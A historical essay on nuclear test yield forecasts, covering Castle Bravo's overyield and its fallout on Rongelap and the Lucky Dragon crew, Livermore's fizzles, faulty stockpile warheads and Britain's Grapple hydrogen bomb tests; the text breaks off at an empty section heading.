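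In the most telling case, Union, only about 5 percent of the lithium was lithium-7, a twelfth of the proportion in Bravo, yet the yield was about twice the forecast. Lithium-7 therefore cannot be the whole cause, unless Union exceeded its forecast for an unrelated reason. That is possible, because the devices differed in more than their fuel, but it would be quite a coincidence for separate mistakes to produce such similar errors in the same direction within two months. Los Alamos has re-examined Union too, and Spivey's list includes a paper by Noah Braun with updated calculations of the shot, also in the classified journal.

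Romeo is the best evidence for the lithium-7 explanation. More than 92 percent of its lithium was lithium-7, and it still yielded 11 Mt. Agnew, its project engineer, recalled that it "worked gangbusters" without enriched lithium. This was very welcome because lithium-6 was expensive to separate and the United States wanted many bombs quickly. Bates and Chadwick's published conclusion concerns only Bravo, and lithium-7 may well have mattered more in Romeo, which contained so much of it.

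The errors do grow with the proportion of lithium-7, from a factor of about 2 for Union to 2.5 for Bravo and 2.8 for Romeo. If Union's error had nothing to do with lithium-7 and the same error affected the other two devices, a factor of about 1.3 remains for Bravo and 1.4 for Romeo. Lithium-7 would then account for roughly 3 of Bravo's 15 Mt, and some other mistake for most of the excess yield. Three devices are too few to establish a trend, and choosing a different value from Union's forecast range would change these figures. But a contribution of that size is perhaps small enough to fit Bates and Chadwick's wording.

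The main mistake probably affected all three devices. An error in the equation of state of lithium deuteride would fit, because the two lithium isotopes are chemically alike and respond to pressure in almost the same way, so the forecasts would have been too low whatever the mixture. Nectar, the last shot of the series, also suggests that the error involved the fusion fuel, since it got most of its energy from fission and came within about 6 percent of its February forecast of 1.8 Mt. Koon, a Livermore device with natural lithium, fell far short of its forecast for separate reasons. Other shared causes would fit equally well, such as a simplification in the calculation of how the fuel burns.

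The designers' reaction to Bravo and Romeo is also hard to reconcile with the lithium-7 account. By the middle of April they had raised the forecast for Union from between 3 and 4 Mt to between 5 and 10. Union contained so little lithium-7 that anyone who thought it was the whole problem would have had little reason to raise the forecast. Thomas's new cross section did not appear until July, two months after the last shot. The designers seem to have concluded that their forecasts for such devices were too low and roughly doubled them. Union's yield fell within the new range, but Romeo and Yankee still exceeded their revised forecasts by a factor of about 1.4. Yankee used the same lithium mixture as Bravo and was fired nine weeks after Bravo's result was known.

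## Why the fallout forecast failed as well

The task force forecast Bravo's fallout separately from its yield, and that forecast also failed. The task force expected no inhabited island to be in danger. Rongelap, an atoll more than 100 miles east of the test site, lay about 40 miles outside the predicted danger zone, but fallout began landing there within about five hours. Some fallout would probably have reached Rongelap even if the yield had been 6 Mt, as forecast.

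### The model before the test

When a nuclear device explodes on the ground, the fireball sucks up soil or coral, and the radioactive products of fission stick to it. To predict where this debris will land, forecasters need to know where in the sky it starts, how fast it falls, and how the wind blows at each height on the way down. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that over the northern Marshall Islands the wind usually blows from the east near the surface, from the west higher up, and from the east again above about 60,000 feet. Forecasters therefore added up a particle's drift layer by layer:

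landing point = starting point + sum over all layers of (wind velocity × layer thickness / falling speed)

The forecasters assumed that the debris would fall at 5,000 feet an hour from a column 15 miles wide. They assumed this column ran from the reef up to the tropopause, the boundary at about 60,000 feet between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Below the tropopause, air gets colder with height, so warm air rises and keeps the air mixed. In the stratosphere, air gets warmer with height, which suppresses mixing, and fine dust can stay up for months. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa circled the Earth at least twice.

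The planners expected the top of Bravo's cloud to reach almost 100,000 feet, well into the stratosphere. They thought the debris there would stay aloft until it had spread out and lost most of its radioactivity.

They also counted only the fallout that would land in the first 12 hours. Earlier tests had suggested a limit of 6 hours, and they doubled it to be safe. But at 5,000 feet an hour, debris from 60,000 feet takes 12 hours to come down, so the limit excluded debris in the stratosphere whether or not it stayed trapped there. Fallout that old is about a twentieth as radioactive as it was one hour after the explosion.

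The planners added two more safety margins. They included particles as small as 70 micrometers across, about the width of a human hair, whereas earlier forecasts had stopped at 100. They also widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These margins allowed for errors in quantities already in the model, but not for a cloud much wider than 15 miles.

### Ivy Mike's missing debris

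The only earlier test of this kind was Ivy Mike, which had also exploded on a coral island and sent its cloud into the stratosphere. The task force searched hard for Mike's fallout but could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. Commander Elbert Pate, its weather officer, concluded that the stratosphere had trapped most of the rest. In March 1953 he proposed relaxing the rule that high-altitude winds had to carry the cloud away from inhabited islands.

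The task force kept the rule because it had no definite proof of trapping. In July Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported that some fallout might have come from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. But the planners believed such debris would take more than 12 hours to land, so they treated the question as having little practical importance.

A simpler explanation for the missing debris was that it had fallen into the sea. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that Mike produced a lot of fallout very similar to Bravo's, but it blew out over the open sea, while the monitoring stations seem to have been on islands. Scientists at a meeting in December 1953, less than three months before Bravo, concluded that no measurement would have detected the debris if it had fallen out. The missing 95 percent was therefore weak evidence for trapping,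 because debris that had sunk in the ocean would have been missing too.

Mike also made the planners less cautious about the islanders. Before that test, the task force had evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, and afterward it found no contamination there. For Castle, with a smaller budget, it decided to evacuate people only if fallout reached them. General Percy Clarkson, the task force's commander, warned the US Pacific command in December 1953 of a "remote possibility" of trouble at populated atolls. The command declined to set aside ships for an evacuation, so Clarkson's staff planned to use the destroyers guarding the test site.

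### A cloud a hundred miles wide

Bravo's fireball swept up some 10 million tons of pulverized coral. The cloud rose to more than 115,000 feet in about five minutes and spread out above the tropopause. Ten minutes after the explosion, its head was 75 miles across and still growing, while its stem was only about 4 miles wide. Clarkson and Graves concluded in Joint Task Force Seven's review, *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), quoted by Kunkle and Ristvet, that the fallout had come from an area about 100 miles across.

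The particles were also much coarser than the planners had assumed. Some at Rongelap measured 500 micrometers, and floating collectors at sea caught grains a millimeter wide. A particle that falls from 60,000 feet in five hours averages 12,000 feet an hour, more than twice the assumed speed. Fine dust can stay in the stratosphere for months, but grit falls straight through it. According to Wellerstein, coral was about the worst material to have under the bomb because it easily breaks into pieces large enough to fall back quickly.

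Widening the source from 15 miles to 100 extends the danger zone by about 42 miles on each side, slightly more than the distance that had seemed to protect Rongelap. When Kunkle and Ristvet redraw the forecast roughly this way, Rongelap and Rongerik, a neighboring atoll with an American weather station, fall inside the zone.

Investigators disagreed about whether the fallout came from the stratosphere. An Air Force reconstruction put 80 percent of the radioactivity in the stem of the cloud, while a Navy laboratory attributed 90 percent of the fallout to the head. Both fitted the readings from the islands, and nobody had measured the fallout over the sea between the islands. Two months after Bravo, scientists sampled the ocean following the Castle Yankee test and found a broad pattern like the Navy's. In 1956, aircraft flew through the clouds of other large surface explosions and measured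 dose rates five to ten times as high in the head as in the stem. The best-known map of Bravo's fallout, a narrow plume that appears in a standard textbook, comes from the Air Force reconstruction, so it is probably wrong.

### Scaling up a Nevada test

The planners had measurements from one small explosion on the ground, a 1.1 kt test in Nevada in 1951. Months before Bravo, the Navy laboratory scaled up that test's fallout pattern to the expected Castle yields, and the result put the inhabited atolls well outside the danger area. After Bravo, scientists repeated the calculation with the true yield of 15 Mt, and the result still put the atolls outside the danger area.

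The method applies the cube-root rule for blast, which here multiplies distances by about 24. But the tropopause and the winds do not change with the size of the bomb. The cloud from a 1.1 kt explosion stays far below the stratosphere, so the Nevada pattern had no counterpart to the main source of Bravo's fallout. Nevada's dry soil also behaves differently from wet coral.

Norair Lulejian, the Air Force officer behind the stem theory, claimed afterward that extrapolating from the Nevada test would have shown the danger and stopped the shot. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the Navy had tried such an extrapolation and it hadn't shown the danger. They are probably right that Lulejian had the wrong mechanism. But in November 1953 he had also warned that people 30 to 40 miles downwind of a multimegaton surface explosion might receive 400 to 800 roentgens, enough to kill many of them. Graves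 had the report by 4 December. Rongelap was much farther away, but the warning was a good reason to want a wider margin.

### How much the high yield mattered

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the design yield, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield. Their evidence is Castle Union, which yielded 6.9 Mt, close to the yield forecast for Bravo. Union's cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

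That is still only 60 percent of the width of Bravo's cloud at the same age. If a 6 Mt Bravo had produced a cloud that eventually reached 60 miles wide, the forecast zone would have been about 22 miles too narrow on each side, and Rongelap might have been outside the worst of the fallout. Union therefore shows that some contamination was likely, but not that it would have been as severe.

The doses from the five Castle shots at Bikini are better evidence that yield was not the main factor. The table gives the external dose, estimated from aerial surveys, that a person staying on Rongelap would have received.

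| Shot | Yield | Fired from | Dose at Rongelap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 Mt | Reef | 180 roentgens |
| Romeo | 11 Mt | Barge | 11 roentgens |
| Koon | 0.11 Mt | Island | 6 roentgens |
| Union | 6.9 Mt | Barge | 3.4 roentgens |
| Yankee | 13.5 Mt | Barge | 1.7 roentgens |

Yankee had 90 percent of Bravo's yield but gave Rongelap only about 1 percent of the dose Bravo did. Koon, with less than a hundredth of Bravo's yield, contaminated Rongelap more than Union or Yankee did. The winds differed from shot to shot, and a device on a barge in deep water throws up much less coral than one on land.

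If Bravo had yielded 6 Mt on the same reef in the same winds, and the dose had fallen in proportion, Rongelap would have received about 70 roentgens. The smaller explosion's narrower cloud might have reduced this further, but the task force's limit for its own men was 3.9 roentgens. People were in the cloud's path because of the mistake about the cloud, and the unexpected yield probably made the harm a good deal worse.

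### The argument over the wind

On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. The task force's weather officers thought this explanation was unfair to them. Clarkson and Graves estimated that the forecast for the important upper winds was off by about 10 degrees, which was a normal error. At Rongelap's distance, that moves the fallout about 20 miles sideways. The error was in the wrong direction, so it may have raised the dose, but it was too small to explain a gap of 40 miles.

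Forty years later, some critics of the test also rejected the story that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. A House subcommittee heard them on 24 February 1994, and the House Committee on Natural Resources published the hearing as *Radiation exposure from Pacific nuclear tests* (1994). Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, said that officials "knew exactly which way the winds were headed" and fired anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Islanders Accuse U.S. in Radiation Case*. In his written statement, he said the winds at 20,000 feet were headed toward Rongelap. He also saw the task force's decision to move its smaller ships farther away before the shot as a sign of guilty knowledge. Thomas Hamilton, who had surveyed thyroid disease in the islands, made a similar claim about the winds.

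At the midnight briefing the forecasters assumed a wind of 10 knots from the west at 10,000 feet, the worst case they could foresee, and their plot pointed toward Rongelap and Rongerik. The commanders went ahead because they thought fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet call the suggestion that commanders knowingly exposed the islanders "insulting nonsense". They argue that this low-level wind did not harm the islands, because falling debris would have spent an hour or two in it and drifted at most 20 miles east before the trade winds carried it back to Bikini. Photographs show the lower part of the cloud hanging over the test site. The small ships moved because the weak winds would keep fallout near Bikini.

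Both authors worked for organizations tied to the testing program and are often scornful of the witnesses at the hearing. But Wellerstein, a historian who calls the disaster "utterly avoidable", also finds no real evidence that anyone deliberately exposed the islanders.

A related charge is that the government planned Project 4.1, a medical study of the islanders, before the test. Kunkle and Ristvet trace that number to a proposed experiment on mice, which planners dropped in 1953, and date the human study to 8 March 1954. The evidence from the hearing better supports a lesser charge, that the commanders knew a wind toward Rongelap was possible and relied on a 12-hour limit that no one had checked for an explosion of this size.

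### The people exposed

On Rongelap the fallout came down as a fine powder that whitened people's hair and the leaves of the trees. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative.

At 2.50 that afternoon, a radiation monitor at the Rongerik weather station went off the top of its scale. The commanders doubted the reading, partly because an aircraft they believed was nearby had reported clean air, though it had changed its route. In the evening they ordered two aircraft to survey the islands, but the orders took about 12 hours to leave the command ship's radio room. At about 1 pm the next day, they learned how bad the fallout was. The task force evacuated Rongerik that day, Rongelap on 3 March and Utirik, a more distant atoll, on 4 March.

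The table gives estimates of the external dose, which excludes radiation from material that people swallowed or breathed in. The figure for the fishermen comes from the National Security Archive, and the others come from Kunkle and Ristvet.

| Group | People | Estimated dose |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 roentgens |
| Rongelap people fishing at Ailinginae | 18 | 80 roentgens |
| American servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 roentgens |
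| Utirik | 154 | 17 roentgens |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | 290 roentgens |

Many of the Rongelap people suffered nausea, skin burns and hair loss, and their blood counts fell. The *Rongelap Report* (1974), by a committee of the Congress of Micronesia, includes photographs of some of the injuries. The servicemen had milder symptoms, and doctors found no acute illness among the people of Utirik. About thirty years after the test, Hamilton's survey found thyroid lumps in 37 percent of the Rongelap group, compared with about 6 percent of people from less contaminated atolls.

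The task force did not evacuate Ailuk, an atoll with about 400 people, although it had the ships to do so and expected doses there well above its own limit. Kunkle and Ristvet think this was arguably a mistake. They also question the return of the Rongelap people in 1957, because doctors had advised that the islanders receive no more radiation for at least 12 years. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes the health effects as long-lasting and says Rongelap became uninhabitable.

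The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat, was about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. The United States had set that boundary to keep spies away, not to mark where fallout might land. The boat reached port on 14 March with traces of ash that scientists later analyzed, and the accident became world news.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September. The National Security Archive gives the cause as liver disease, possibly aggravated by radiation. American doctors blamed his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, but he needed that treatment because of the fallout. The United States gave his widow a million yen, then worth about $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses caused by the tests. The Marshallese exposed to Bravo's fallout received no compensation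 until the mid-1960s.

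## Tests that fell short of their forecast

Most of the large Castle devices exceeded their forecasts, but Castle Koon, fired five weeks after Bravo, released only about a ninth of the energy its designers expected. Physicists call a test that falls far short of its intended yield a fizzle. Koon was still about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

A fission device can fizzle if a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the explosives have finished squeezing the core. The energy released then pushes the material apart before much of it has split. The reaction can also start on time but run too slowly or stop too soon. If the number of fissions doubles with each generation of neutrons, a reaction that stops five generations early releases about 3 percent of the intended energy.

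The secondary of a hydrogen bomb may also fail to ignite, often because of a problem in the primary. Miller, Brown and Alonso explain in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987) that designers "boost" a modern primary by putting some fusion fuel inside it, which gives off neutrons that greatly speed up the fission. If the boost is weaker than expected, the primary may be too weak to ignite the secondary, so a problem in a small part of the bomb can eliminate nearly all of the yield.

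### Ruth and Ray, 1953

The Livermore laboratory opened in California in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and its first two tests were disappointing. Both devices, Ruth and Ray, used a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen instead of uranium metal. Teller, who led weapons design, wanted to see how well this fuel would support fusion. *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020), a Physics and History post by Tom Ramos, who has written a history of the laboratory, says the designers aimed for only about 1 to 2 kt because a small explosion would make the fuel's behavior easier to measure. But an engineer told a safety official that Ruth could yield as much as 30 kt, so the test crew had to put the device on a 300-foot tower to limit the fallout.

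Ruth exploded in Nevada on 31 March 1953. Physics and History puts the yield at about 80 tons, though the usual figure is 200. In its magazine, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) quotes the deputy test director's report that only a third of the tower vaporized and "more than half of it remained standing". According to an unconfirmed rumor, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, sent a telegram asking if his laboratory could use the tower next. The forecast was too high by a factor of between 5 and 25, depending on the yield figure and the end of the forecast range used.

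Ray followed on 11 April, on a 100-foot tower, and also yielded about 200 tons. Ramos calls it another fizzle. According to Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests, Ray had a separate forecast of 0.5 to 1 kt and was not considered a failure. Even by that forecast, Ray fell short by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is at least as large as Bravo's error. Ruth and Ray were very similar devices, and the designers may have lowered Ray's forecast after seeing Ruth's result.

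The usual explanation is that the heavy hydrogen slowed the neutrons more than the designers expected. Slower neutrons take longer to cause the next fission, so fewer generations occur before the material flies apart. Ramos, who had read some three dozen documents from the time, told a surprised reader of the post that he had expected so large an error. He wrote that a big part of the problem was that nobody had equations of state for such compounds, a gap that had already troubled Feynman during the war. Bates and Chadwick suspect that poor equations of state also threw off the Bravo forecast, although that one was much too low rather than much too high.

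### Castle Koon, 1954

Livermore had two devices in the Castle series. *Koon* (Physics and History, 2020) describes how their design changed as the calculations improved, until Teller worried that his original concept was being lost. The laboratory therefore decided to test one device close to that concept and another that followed the calculations. The latter, Koon, was the size of a railway car.

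The designers expected Koon to yield about 1 Mt, within a range of 0.33 to 3.5 Mt. When it was fired on 7 April 1954, it released 0.11 Mt, about a ninth of the expected yield and a third of the lowest yield in the range. About 0.1 Mt came from the primary, which Livermore had borrowed from Los Alamos because it had no proven primary of its own. The secondary, which was supposed to provide most of the yield, added only about 0.01 Mt. If the primary did roughly what the designers expected, they overestimated the secondary's contribution by a factor of about 90.

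Koon's forecast range, which ran from a third of the expected yield to three and a half times as much, seems to have made no allowance for a failed secondary. If the secondary of such a device fails to ignite, the yield is roughly that of the primary alone, which in this case was far below the range's lower limit of 0.33 Mt. The official forecast for Trinity, by contrast, probably allowed for a failed implosion.

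Analysts found after the test that neutrons from the primary had heated the secondary too early, making it harder to compress. This was a simple design flaw, unrelated to the secondary's novel shape. Livermore's other device had the same flaw and used liquid fuel, which Bravo had just made obsolete. Herbert York, the laboratory's director, canceled its test, which angered Teller.

The cause of Koon's failure is known, while the cause of Bravo's excess yield is still uncertain. One likely reason is that Koon's failure was easier to locate, because the primary had worked and the secondary had not. Livermore also had to understand the failure before it could decide what to do with the other device. Los Alamos had less need to explain Bravo, which was a great success as a weapon, and could simply raise its later forecasts. Outsiders can't check the explanation of Koon either, because the calculations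 behind it are not public.

Koon was Livermore's third disappointing test in a row, and the laboratory's critics used the result against it. Bradbury wrote that "brilliant new ideas have not appeared" and again proposed putting Livermore's weapons work under Los Alamos. Rabi, who then led the government's main committee of scientific advisers on atomic energy, called Livermore's part in Castle "amateurish". Both men had other quarrels with Livermore's leaders. Los Alamos had also just misjudged several of its own devices by a factor of 2 or more, but those devices had exceeded their forecasts.

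### Weapons already in service

Ruth, Ray and Koon were experiments, which are supposed to reveal mistakes. Faults are more worrying in weapons that soldiers already have. Several such American weapons turned out to be faulty after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing for almost three years.

The clearest case is the W52, the warhead of the Army's Sergeant missile. It was almost ready for production in 1959 when two accidents with its type of high explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer and somewhat less energetic explosive. Because of the testing moratorium, the designers could check the change only with computer calculations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Miller and colleagues report that the designers were so confident that they did not test the warhead as soon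 as testing resumed. It entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the yield was only a fraction of the forecast and too low to be militarily useful. The designers had a new version working within three months.

The W45, a Livermore warhead for the Navy's Terrier missile, contained radioactive material that decayed in storage. The rate of decay was easy to calculate, but the effect on the explosion was hard to predict. When Livermore tested an artificially or naturally aged warhead after the moratorium, it gave half the expected yield. An aged B43 bomb from Los Alamos also gave half. The results were a shock because five other types of weapon were sensitive to aging in the same way. Better maintenance could deal with the problem, but the laboratories hadn't known before the tests that it was needed.

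Inspections also revealed defects. Inspectors found that corrosion was jamming a safety mechanism in the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. Many of the warheads would have been duds, and the number was growing as they aged. Livermore had added the mechanism because the moratorium kept it from testing a primary that would be safe without one. The Terrier and Polaris warheads had helped Livermore recover its reputation after Koon.

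Miller, Brown and Alonso were senior staff at Livermore, and they wrote to persuade Congress not to restrict testing further. Another Livermore physicist, Ray Kidder, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that the W45, W47 and W52 were not adequately tested before they entered service. His 1987 study *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* concludes that the problems with 14 often-cited designs had little if any relevance to that year's stockpile.

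Kidder has a good point that a country under a test ban could keep the weapons it has tested well and stop changing them. But Miller and colleagues are right that the designers had thought these weapons were adequately tested. Whatever one thinks of a test ban, the W52 is a clear case of overconfidence, because Los Alamos could have tested the warhead before it entered service and chose not to.

### How the shortfalls compare with the overyields

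The table sets the shortfalls beside the largest overyields. The W52 is missing because its yield is not public.

| Test | Forecast | Yield | Factor error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 4 kt | 24.8 kt | 6.2 | Over |
| Castle Bravo | 6 Mt | 15 Mt | 2.5 | Over |
| Castle Romeo | 4 Mt | 11 Mt | 2.8 | Over |
| Ruth | 1 to 2 kt | 0.08 to 0.2 kt | 5 to 25 | Short |
| Ray | 0.5 to 1 kt | 0.2 kt | 2.5 to 5 | Short |
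| Castle Koon | 1 Mt | 0.11 Mt | 9 | Short |
| Aged W45 and B43 | Not public | Half the forecast | 2 | Short |

By ratio, the worst shortfalls are larger than the worst overyields, as one would expect, because a bomb can't release more energy than its fuel contains. A device forecast to burn a third of its fuel can exceed the forecast by at most a factor of 3, unless its designers have overlooked some of the material that can react. But its yield can fall short by any factor. Trinity could exceed its forecast by so much partly because the forecast was so low.

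Two-stage bombs are also prone to failing badly. The second stage tends either to ignite and release a great deal of energy or to fail to ignite and release very little, so intermediate yields may be less likely than either extreme. A forecast for such a device would be more useful if it gave the chance of ignition and a separate yield for each outcome, rather than a single most probable yield.

In absolute terms, Bravo's error was the largest. It exceeded its forecast by 9 Mt, while Koon fell short by 0.9 Mt and Ruth by less than 2 kt. A larger yield than predicted is therefore the more dangerous mistake for people near a test site. A shortfall matters more in a deployed weapon, because a government may be relying on a bomb that doesn't work.

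### New designs and modified old ones

Miller and colleagues say that by the 1980s, modified versions of old designs tended to fail more often than new designs. Designers usually predicted the first test of a new device correctly, and the shortfalls tended to come later, when they adapted the device for use as a weapon.

Few tests of new devices fell short of their forecast, for two main reasons. Most of the "new" devices were variations on established technology, and experienced designers made or reviewed the forecasts. Designers also built a generous safety margin into a first test. They later trimmed that margin to save weight, add safety features or make the weapon work in extreme conditions. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, had passed earlier nuclear tests and many non-nuclear ones, including some in the cold. Just as it was ready for deployment, it underwent a nuclear test at the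 lowest temperature it had to withstand, and the primary's yield was too small to have ignited the secondary.

Small changes could also lower a warhead's yield unexpectedly. Livermore had already tested a version of the W68, a submarine missile warhead, with a more stable explosive, but when it rebuilt the warhead with that explosive, the yield was lower than expected. A production model of the W84, another cruise missile warhead, also fell short, although the laboratory had judged each difference from the tested version to be harmless. In 1987 Miller and colleagues still could not explain either shortfall.

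The early 1950s were different because many of the devices were new. Ruth, Ray and Koon fell far short of their predicted yields, while most of the Los Alamos devices in the Castle series far exceeded theirs. Los Alamos predicted the yields of more familiar fission devices much more accurately. Navy researchers studying the effects of nuclear explosions on aircraft recorded planned and measured yields for five Los Alamos devices in the same 1953 series as Ruth and Ray.

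| Test | Planned yield | Measured yield | Factor error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie | 15 kt | 16.2 kt | 1.1 | Over |
| Nancy | 40 kt | 24.5 kt | 1.6 | Short |
| Simon | 33 kt | 43.4 kt | 1.3 | Over |
| Harry | 37 kt | 27 kt | 1.4 | Short |
| Encore | 31 kt | 26 kt | 1.2 | Short |

Nancy, the first test of a new primary, had the largest error of the five. A month later Simon tested a modified version, which exceeded its forecast. None of the five was off by a factor of 2 or more, while Ruth was off by a factor of at least 5. This suggests really new designs were harder to predict, though five tests is a small sample and Livermore's designers were also less experienced.

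How far a design is from anything its designers have tested, and how much margin it has, probably matter more than whether it counts as new. The W52 was a modified design, but its new explosive was a major change. Its designers may also have been less careful because it was a modification.

No one outside the laboratories can calculate how often designs failed, because forecasts are public for only a small share of the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests. The public cases are also a biased sample, since fizzles that embarrassed a new laboratory and overyields that injured people attract more attention than accurate forecasts. Miller and colleagues were writing about reliability, so they had no reason to list weapons that exceeded their forecasts. They describe several shortfalls without giving a number, and they refer to one weapon only as "WXX" because its problem was secret.

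Britain fell short in 1957, North Korea did in 2006, and India may have in 1998, but shortfalls outside the United States are even harder to study. Some failures can't be identified even from the official American list, because for many tests the government announced only a range, such as "less than 20 kt", which would fit a 15 kt device that worked perfectly or one that fizzled at 1 kt.

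## Britain's Grapple tests: what was announced and what was achieved

In May and June 1957 Britain exploded three large bombs over Malden Island in the central Pacific. These were the first shots of Operation Grapple, the series in which Britain learned to make a hydrogen bomb. The government said all three were "in the megaton range", but the two hydrogen bombs yielded only 0.3 and 0.2 Mt. The other bomb, a very large fission device, yielded 0.72 Mt. Ministers learned of the first shortfall within a week, and the government kept the true yields secret until 1993.

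### Why Britain needed a megaton

In the summer of 1954, soon after the Castle tests, Winston Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992) quotes Churchill warning his cabinet that Britain could not keep its influence in the world without "the most up-to-date nuclear weapons". Norris adds that the British worried less about Soviet aggression than about American adventurism, and hoped that a bomb of their own would help them restrain Washington. The military chiefs had a more practical reason: as the journalist Brian Cathcart notes in *A myth exploded*, a hydrogen bomb could miss its target by a long way and still destroy it.

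Britain also wanted American help. British physicists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the McMahon Act of 1946 barred the US government from sharing weapons information with other countries. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, later called renewed cooperation "the great prize". Geoffrey Chapman, who studied the government's papers for RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, describes several other pressures. The failed invasion of Egypt in 1956 had damaged Britain's prestige, and a defense review in April 1957 relied more on nuclear weapons so that the government could cut conventional forces.

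Britain had little time to test. Public alarm about fallout had grown since Bravo, and the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a halt to testing. At home, the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, proposed postponing the British test while the government sought an international agreement, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. *Grappling with the Bomb* (Maclellan, 2017) quotes a July 1957 message from Macmillan to New Zealand's prime minister, which said that Britain "might be obliged to acquiesce" if the United Nations called for a suspension of tests.

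A test ban could have come into force before the hydrogen bomb worked, so the designers prepared a fallback, a fission bomb much larger than any Britain had built. It would use a lot of scarce fissile material, but they could be fairly sure it would explode as planned.

The megaton was mostly a political target. In June 1956 Macmillan's predecessor, Anthony Eden, had told Parliament that the coming tests would be "in the megaton range", and this became the public standard for success. A 0.3 Mt bomb was a failure by that standard, although it was about twenty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

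### Five shots in twelve months

The designers worked at Aldermaston, west of London, under William Penney, a veteran of Los Alamos. His deputy, William Cook, ran the hydrogen bomb program. The table shows their results from May 1957 to April 1958, with yields from Maclellan.

| Test | Date | Type | Forecast | Yield | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Granite | 15 May 1957 | Two-stage | About 1 Mt | 0.3 Mt | 3.3, short |
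| Orange Herald | 31 May 1957 | Large fission bomb | Close to the result | 0.72 Mt | About 1 |
| Purple Granite | 19 June 1957 | Two-stage | About 1 Mt | 0.2 Mt | 5, short |
| Grapple X | 8 November 1957 | Two-stage | 1 Mt | 1.8 Mt | 1.8, over |
| Grapple Y | 28 April 1958 | Two-stage | Up to 3 Mt | 2.8 Mt | About 1.1, short |

Some accounts put Orange Herald as high as 0.8 Mt and Grapple Y at about 3 Mt. Maclellan cites the official history, Arnold and Pyne's *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001), as confirming that only three of the nine Grapple tests reached a megaton, none of them at Malden Island.

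Short Granite was a partial success. Most of its energy came from the secondary, whereas the secondary of Livermore's Koon had added almost nothing. Penney pointed out that the Russians had not managed this "until their third or fourth big shot". He blamed the low yield partly on "one stupid mistake", which he thought had reduced it by perhaps 100 kt. But another 100 kt would have brought the yield to only 0.4 Mt, so most of the shortfall must have had some other cause.

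The team dropped its plan to test a larger version and instead fired Purple Granite, a version of Short Granite with a few modifications. The modifications should have raised the yield, but it fell by a third. This is fairly good evidence that in June the designers still did not understand what had gone wrong in May. That evening Cook told the task force commander, Wilfrid Oulton, "We haven't got it quite right," and said they would have to do it all again before a ban came into force.

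Orange Herald was the fallback. It contained some fusion fuel to boost the fission, but its yield was close to what the Aldermaston theorist John Corner had estimated for the same bomb without a boost, so the fuel may have contributed nothing. Even so, its predicted yield was the most accurate of the three, and it was for the most familiar kind of device. Orange Herald gave Britain a bomb of nearly a megaton, but it was extremely expensive, and a single-stage bomb can't be made much more powerful and still be practical to deliver.

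Corner and his colleagues concluded that the Granite devices had not compressed their fusion fuel enough. One cause was a well-known fluid instability. When a light material pushes on a dense one, small ripples at the boundary grow until the two mix, which spoils the compression. For Grapple X, the team chose a more powerful primary and a much simpler secondary, which was probably also easier to calculate. Cathcart says an IBM computer bought from the United States may also have helped.

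Grapple X yielded 1.8 Mt against a forecast of 1 Mt. Less than five months earlier, the same designers' Purple Granite had yielded 0.2 Mt, a fifth of its forecast. The designers had found changes that worked, but they could not yet calculate how well the changes would work. They would have been wrong to trust the earlier forecasts and assume that the design needed only small repairs, and probably also wrong to scale up from Purple Granite's yield.

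The high yield mattered more than it would have at Malden Island because the task force, to save time and money, had moved the test to the waters off Christmas Island, where some 3,000 men were living about 20 nautical miles from the explosion. The yield was within the test's 2 Mt safety limit, but the blast damaged buildings, fuel tanks and helicopters.

Grapple X got most of its energy from fission and used a lot of highly enriched uranium. The designers wanted a bomb that relied more on fusion, which they achieved with Grapple Y. Its yield was 1.4 times the safety limit, which was again 2 Mt, but almost exactly matched the 3 Mt that Keith Roberts, a theorist at Aldermaston, had calculated it could reach before the test.

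Roberts suggested a modification to reduce the yield, but Cook opposed it because he feared it might make the test fail. The Grapple Y planners kept a limit that one of their own theorists had told them the bomb might exceed. At Bravo, by contrast, the man in charge of the scientific work had set a limit for protecting people that was higher than the actual yield.

The day after Grapple Y, Macmillan told Parliament that early indications suggested negligible fallout. Maclellan reports that the bomb exploded closer to the sea than expected and drew water and debris into its cloud. Many veterans believe that fallout from this test landed on the ships and the main camp, and they blame it for later illnesses. Successive British governments have not accepted their claims.

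The last four Grapple tests, known as Grapple Z, followed in August and September 1958. Two were fission devices of about 25 kt, hung from balloons, and two were hydrogen bombs that yielded 1 Mt and 0.8 Mt. The testing moratorium began that autumn, and Britain did not test a bomb in the atmosphere again.

### What ministers and newspapers said

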